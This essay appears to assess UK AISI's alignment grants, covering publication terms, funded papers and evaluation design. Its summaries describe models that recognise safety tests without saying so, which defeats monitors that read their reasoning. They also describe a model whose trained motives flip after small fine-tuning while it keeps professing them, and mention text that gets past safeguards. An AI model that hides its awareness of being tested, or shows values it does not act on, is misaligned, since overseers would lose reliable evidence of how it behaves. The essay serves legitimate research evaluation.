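It is usually possible to separate a finding from the instructions for using it. The public can learn that a safeguard fails without seeing the text that defeats it. An agreement could be built around that distinction, with terms such as these:

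1. The grant holder may publish without approval. If a paper contains working instructions that would help a reader cause serious harm, she must send those passages to DSIT 10 working days before publication.
2. DSIT may delay those passages only by giving written reasons within the 10 days. It must identify each passage, describe the harm and explain why editing would not prevent it. If it misses the deadline, she may publish.
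3. The delay ends after 90 days unless the appeal panel extends it. The panel may extend it for up to six months at a time.
4. The grant holder may appeal at any point to a panel of three. DSIT and the host each choose one member, and those two choose a chair who works for neither the government nor an AI company. The panel decides within 20 working days, and both sides must accept its decision.
5. DSIT may not delay a passage because it criticises policy or embarrasses the government, a funder or a company. The grant holder may always publish her general conclusions and state that DSIT has delayed some details.
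6. DSIT may not publish the delayed passages. It may share them only with people who need them to reduce the danger.
7. If DSIT cuts or ends the grant within six months of a dispute, it must give written reasons, and the grant holder may appeal to the same panel.

Under these terms, the researcher who found the text that defeats safeguards could announce her discovery after 10 working days and withhold the text itself for 90 days while the companies worked on a fix. The researcher whose paper criticised AISI's tests wouldn't have to send DSIT anything, because the paper contains no dangerous instructions.

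The time limit works less well for open-weight models, because companies can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Instructions for making a pathogen will also be just as dangerous after 90 days. The panel therefore needs the power to extend a delay. The limit would still be useful, because officials would have to persuade someone outside government that the danger remained.

A bigger weakness in the scheme is that researchers would decide for themselves whether their papers contained dangerous instructions, and a careless or overconfident one could get this wrong. AISI could reduce this risk by agreeing with each team, before the grant starts, on examples of what it must submit. The list might fill a page for a project on biological misuse and be empty for one on game theory.

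The panel would not cost much. If 60 projects each produced two papers and one paper in 20 led to an appeal, the panel would hear six appeals. With three members each spending three days on an appeal, that would take 54 working days. Finding members could be harder, since they would need security clearance and technical knowledge and could not have close ties to the applicant, AISI or the companies. AISI could share a panel with its Canadian and Australian partners.

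These clauses belong in the grant letter. Under DSIT's order of precedence, the letter overrides everything else and the researcher's application comes close to last, so any conflicting standard term would override a promise of open publication made in the application. AISI should also publish how many papers it delays each year, how long the delays last and how many appeals succeed. Long delays for papers about AISI's own work, or several grants that end soon after a dispute, would suggest that officials were using the security clause to avoid criticism.

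## Judging what the support achieved

Researchers with AISI grants have started to publish results. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 are about models that recognise when they are in a test, training a model to have particular motives, and AI that works out where someone took a photo. All three teams learned something useful, but it is harder to tell whether they needed AISI's support, because good researchers often find other funding.

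### Detecting when a model recognises a test

A safety test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Testers normally check for this by searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but this may be becoming less useful. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's own work on two versions of Claude. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned the test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

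Researchers could instead look for signs of recognition in the model's activations. To check a detector built this way, they need to know when the model recognised a test, and asking it later doesn't show whether it did so in the original conversation. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, while keeping any mention of the test out of its reasoning.

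They then tried three kinds of detector, including ten simple classifiers and 22 versions of a tool that translates activations into words. They built every detector from the original model, so that none could learn to look for the symbol. None consistently did better than chance.

That result is only as reliable as the symbol, which worked much better on some tests than others. With a prompt reminding the model of its special behaviour, § appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers, rising to 94.3% when the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation. On Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether AI agents misbehave, it appeared in 0.2% of answers, and this barely changed when the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation. The original model had remarked on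 the purpose of that test in 13.5% of cases, so a missing § there is probably weak evidence of what the model recognised.

The researchers consider this an easy case because their model relies on obvious clues, such as the format of an exam question. If detectors fail here, they may well fail on subtler cases too. But the study used only one model, and the extra training may have changed its activations enough to make detectors built from the original model unreliable.

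The paper credits the Alignment Project, and its authors include Sahar Abdelnabi, who holds one of the project's grants. According to the ELLIS Institute, her team's grant pays for five full-time researchers, which amounts to ten person-years of research over two years. The paper appeared about nine months after the institute announced the award. It isn't clear how many of the paper's four authors the grant pays.

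### Training a model to have particular motives

Geodesic's experiments on Isambard-AI suggested that stories about well-behaved AI could improve a model's behaviour. Alignment midtraining uses a similar idea, in which a developer gives a partly trained model many documents about how it should behave before teaching it to work as an assistant.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lesson lasts. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could either follow a charter that shares the work fairly or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about the charter, and another copy on the same amount of text about clerks who maximise profit.

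Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. The researchers then tested them on voyages where the two motives led to different choices, and each copy usually followed its earlier training. But when the researchers repeated the exercise with 164 of the examples, or 2%, favouring the opposite motive, the earlier training no longer had much effect.

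| Earlier training | Choices that followed it after neutral examples | Choices that followed it after 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The paper gives the size of the conflicting examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. By either figure, the earlier training contained more than 2,000 times as much text. The charter-trained model's replies in conversation also included praise for the charter about as often as before, so a tester who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

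Midtraining did help somewhat. The researchers left two of the charter's seven rules out of the job examples to see whether the model would apply them anyway. It followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. These rates are some way short of what a developer would need from a model that has to behave well in situations it hasn't been shown.

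Baines and colleagues ran most versions of the experiment only once because of the time and computing required. More computing would have improved the study by letting them check whether chance affected the results. They also point out that their invented world is simple and that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the experiment.

The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded the work, though the paper doesn't include the amount each gave. Anthropic, which also backs the Alignment Project, had published more encouraging results on midtraining a few months earlier. Its support evidently did not stop a grant holder from publishing doubts about the technique.

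### Working out where someone took a photo

In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), Grainge, Waheed and colleagues studied a more everyday danger, that a stalker could give an AI model a photo from social media and ask where it was taken. The researchers tested 25 models on four collections of photos, after removing any hidden location data.

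GPT-4.1 did best. In a collection of photos resembling social media posts, it placed 61% within one kilometre of the right spot. On street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 kilometres. The researchers concluded that the models were better suited to finding people than to helpful tasks such as disaster response, which require recognising all kinds of places.

Some low scores reflected refusals. OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give a usable position in 61.4% of cases across the four collections, mostly because it refused to answer. Its score of 24% on the social media photos therefore doesn't show how well it could do if someone got around its refusals. The best open-weight model reached 36%.

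About 85% of the photos in the social media collection contained text, so the models may sometimes have read a sign rather than recognised a street. Half the photos came from the United States. The study covers only models available by August 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate.

This work came from PRIV-LOC, one of the 20 Systemic projects, which another programme, Responsible AI UK, also supported. AISI says the project aims to assess and reduce the privacy risk, but this paper only assesses it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since cited the study in work on a defence, which alters photos so that AI models misjudge where they were taken. The researchers work in China and have no apparent connection to PRIV-LOC. Their citation is a small sign that the work has reached people outside the project, though they could have made the same point by citing other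 studies.

### Projects that were still plans

AISI's February 2026 announcement described three other Alignment Project grants in some detail, but all three were still plans with no results.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli proposed the clearest test. They study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach, but theirs should reach them with known probabilities. They planned to try it on larger models and see whether a change to the model's design made training faster, then test whether they could steer training towards safer solutions. The method could give developers a better optimiser without making their models any safer.

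LawZero's Scientist AI will track where information on the web comes from and how much to trust it. One part will propose explanations and another will check them, and they will communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also plans to train the checking part to act on its own as little as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. UK AISI doesn't explain how the team will measure success. A fair test would compare Scientist AI with an ordinary model of similar ability, since a system can easily avoid deceiving people if it isn't very capable.

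Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and their colleagues planned to model how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time, and to study what happens if its designers make it forget some of what it learns. This kind of theory is difficult to judge by experiment. A proof may be correct but rest on assumptions that no real AI system meets, so the best evidence of success would be a developer using the theory to design something.

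Many of the Systemic projects will also need their own measures of success. Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London concerns workers' ability to deal with AI risks, and Haris Shuaib leads another on supervising language models in medicine. If hospital staff catch more of a model's mistakes, the medical project has succeeded even if it produces no academic paper. In its *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024), AISI promised benefits that included more AI safety research and a leading role for the UK. AISI can count the research, but it would be hard to say how much 20 small projects contributed to the UK's position.

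The Challenge Fund is even harder to assess because it has no public list of winners, and papers that credit it are hard to find.

### Which research to credit to AISI

The easiest way to find results is to search papers' acknowledgements for the names of AISI's schemes, but this can give AISI too much credit when a paper also had other support. Baines and colleagues had two funders, and the photo study had three sources of support. If every funder counts such papers in full, together they will report two or three times as much research as they paid for.

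The same search can also miss AISI's help. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges the Bristol supercomputing centre for time on Isambard and several people for comments, including Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. The acknowledgements don't mention an AISI grant, so an evaluator looking only for grants would overlook both the public computing time and the advice.

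Coalition funding also makes it harder to identify the work AISI supported. One author of *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) had support from ARIA, and the work used OpenAI's models through a programme for academics. ARIA and OpenAI both back the Alignment Project, but nothing in the acknowledgements connects the paper to it. Brooks describes the four Canadian alignment projects as part of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's own research programme, so their authors may credit that programme and omit AISI's support.

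AISI could solve most of this by giving each grant a public reference number and asking researchers to include it in their papers. It could use the same number for computing credits. DSIT's example agreement already requires grant holders to acknowledge their funding, so this would add very little work.

### Research that would have happened anyway

Even a perfect list of papers would not show whether the research would have happened without the support. In all three of the published examples, someone was already working on the subject. Abdelnabi co-wrote a 2025 study of models' awareness of being tested before her team won its grant. Members of the photo team had tested how well AI models recognise places, for use in robots, and published that work in January 2025, just before the Systemic projects were due to start.

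Midtraining was attracting even more research. In March 2026, six months before Baines and colleagues published their own doubts, OpenAI researchers reported that its effects tended to fade when a model received further training in reasoning. Someone would probably have tested the technique's weaknesses without AISI's money, but they might not have published the results in as much detail. A company would also have had less reason to look for problems in its own method.

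AISI may still have made a large difference to each team. Five full-time researchers can do far more than a professor with a few spare hours, and a grant can make work happen sooner or on a larger scale. A count of papers does not measure any of this. For example, a team that uses its credits to run every experiment three times can make its paper more reliable, but the result still counts as one paper.

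The cost per result is much higher once an evaluator excludes work that would have happened anyway. Suppose 48 of the Alignment Project's 60 teams finish their main research project. Dividing £27 million by 48 gives about £560,000 per finished project. If 30 of the 60 teams would have finished without a grant, AISI added only 18 finished projects, at £1.5 million each. That could still be good value, but to judge this AISI would need a reasonable estimate of how many teams would have finished without a grant.

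### Following up the teams that missed out

The 41 shortlisted teams that AISI turned down are the best available guide to what the winners would have done without a grant. Like the winners, they passed the first stage, spent four weeks with a sponsor and wrote a proposal. AISI therefore has a written plan from all 101 shortlisted teams, and an evaluator could check two or three years later what happened to each plan.

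The evaluator should choose the measures before seeing any results. Five would cover most of what AISI hopes to achieve.

| Outcome | What to check | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | Did the team complete the main experiment or proof it proposed? | An unfunded team may finish a much smaller version |
| Use by others | Has anyone outside the team used its code, data or theory? | A citation may be no more than a passing mention |
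| Adoption by developers | Does an AI company use the method to train or test models? | Companies keep many of their methods secret |
| Negative results published | What share of the planned experiments have public results, including failures? | Teams may change their plans for good reasons |
| Researchers who stay | Are the people named in the proposal still working on alignment a year after the planned end date? | Professors rarely leave their posts, so junior staff are more informative |

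Donnelly and colleagues offer their model for testing new detectors, so an evaluator could count the outside teams that use it. Their paper and the one by Baines and colleagues both report that a promising method did not work, which is encouraging because researchers often leave failures unpublished. But two papers can't show how many failed experiments other grant holders have not published. The original proposals would help, since they list what each team said it would try.

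UK AISI can require reports from the winning teams, but it would need the voluntary cooperation of the 41 unsuccessful ones. Teams that gave up on their research would be the least likely to reply. If 25 teams replied and 15 of them had finished their research, the completion rate would appear to be 60%, but the true rate would be 37% if the other 16 had all given up. AISI could offer each team £500 for its time, at a total cost of £20,500, and look for published work by any that still did not reply.

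### Why the comparison would be uncertain

The funded and unfunded teams differed from the start, because the panel tried to choose the better proposals. Suppose 80% of the funded teams finish their research and 50% of the unfunded teams do. The 30-point gap suggests that the grants added 18 finished projects. But the funded teams may have been more capable, and 65% of them might have finished without a grant. In that case the grants added only nine finished projects, at £3 million each.

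An evaluator could reduce this problem by comparing the weakest proposals that AISI funded with the strongest that it rejected. Reviewers can't reliably tell such proposals apart, so the two groups of teams should be similar, but there would be very few teams to compare. The next table shows the smallest difference in completion rates that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that about half the teams finish.

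| Comparison | Funded teams | Unfunded teams | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Alignment Project finalists | 60 | 41 | About 28 percentage points |
| Finalists from the Alignment Project and Systemic grants | 80 | 103 | About 21 percentage points |
| Alignment Project teams closest to the funding line | 15 | 15 | About 51 percentage points |

With 15 teams on each side, the study would probably detect only a very large effect. Using all the finalists gives a more precise estimate but mixes the effect of the money with the quality of the teams. Reporting both estimates would be sensible, to see whether they agree on the direction of the effect.

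The Systemic grants could help because AISI reported 82 shortlisted applications, which leaves 62 unsuccessful ones. If AISI, which made the final choice, sometimes funded only one of two proposals that the expert panel had rated equally, those pairs would make an especially good comparison. The two schemes are hard to combine, though, because a £200,000 project on hospital AI and a £1 million project on game theory need different measures of success.

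Some teams may belong to more than one group. Applicants to the Alignment Project asked the AI Security Institute whether they could reuse proposals rejected under its earlier schemes, so a team that failed in one competition may have won money in another. The evaluator would have to check the names across all three schemes.

Other funders may also have supported some of the 41. The comparison should include that support, because a team that easily finds another funder had less need of AISI. But that funder then has less to spend on other researchers, and the evaluator won't see who loses out. The comparison also can't measure the value of AISI's four weeks of advice, because both groups received it.

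### What grants achieved in other fields

Studies in other fields have compared applicants close to the funding line, usually with hundreds or thousands of applications. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) examined applications to the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attributed this small effect to researchers who missed out usually finding money elsewhere.

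Grants seem to matter more to people at the start of their careers. In *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (2011), the same two economists found that a fellowship also led to about one extra publication in five years. Because young researchers publish less, that was an increase of about 20%.

Narrowly winning a grant can also help a researcher get more funding later. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, studied a Dutch programme for researchers who had recently finished their PhDs. Applicants just above the funding cutoff received more than twice as much research funding over the following eight years as those just below it. The study found no evidence that this was because the winners did better work with their first grant. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for funding less often.

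Missing out on a grant doesn't always harm a researcher's later work. In *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (2019), Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang followed junior applicants to the National Institutes of Health. Narrowly missing a grant made applicants more likely to leave the agency's system permanently, but over the long run those who stayed produced work with more impact than the narrow winners did. The departure of some weaker researchers could explain part of this difference, though the study found that it didn't explain all of it.

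*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found a much larger effect for small companies. An early-stage research grant from the US Department of Energy roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital. The effect was stronger for companies that had more trouble raising money.

AISI's grants could fall anywhere in this range. A senior professor at Stanford or Yale probably resembles the established medical researchers, who could apply for funding elsewhere. A new non-profit or a postdoctoral researcher moving into alignment may have far fewer options. Alignment also had less alternative funding than medicine. Transformer put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for alignment and oversight at $12 million, or roughly £9 million, a third of what AISI says it awarded in the Alignment Project's first round. The shortage of other funding is some reason to expect an effect larger than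 7%. However, the medical studies counted publications, and a small rise in publications could hide a bigger change in what researchers chose to study.

The Dutch and American results also suggest that AISI should track what happens to its unsuccessful applicants. If a talented newcomer gives up on alignment after a narrow rejection, the field loses her future work as well as the project she proposed. A short note saying she came close would cost AISI almost nothing and might persuade her to try again.

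### Official scrutiny of the grants

No official evaluation or audit of AISI's grants appears to be public, and no parliamentary committee seems to have examined them in detail. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, reports that AISI's mandate and independence have been questioned during parliamentary scrutiny, but those questions concern the institute's wider role rather than the quality of the research it funds.

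It is still early for a full evaluation. A two-year project that began in February 2026 will end in early 2028, and its last papers may not appear until 2029. The Systemic projects should be ready to evaluate sooner. Grant holders' reports and spending records can show whether a team did what it promised and spent the money properly, but not what it would have done without the grant.

The AI Security Institute asks Challenge Fund applicants to propose research that would not otherwise occur, which gives them an incentive to say that their projects depend on the money. It would be more useful to ask what they will do if AISI turns them down. They might run a smaller experiment, wait a year or drop the idea. Applicants could still answer tactically, but an evaluator could later compare the unsuccessful applicants' answers with what they did and learn how far to trust such claims.

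AISI can't recreate much of this information later, so it should keep every reviewer's score and the panel's ranking of the finalists, including any changes made when new money arrived. The next application form could ask applicants for permission to contact them in two years, whether or not they win. An outside evaluator who spent two days on each of the 101 Alignment Project finalists would need about a year. At £80,000 for the evaluator and £20,500 for the unsuccessful teams, the study would cost less than 0.4% of the £27 million.
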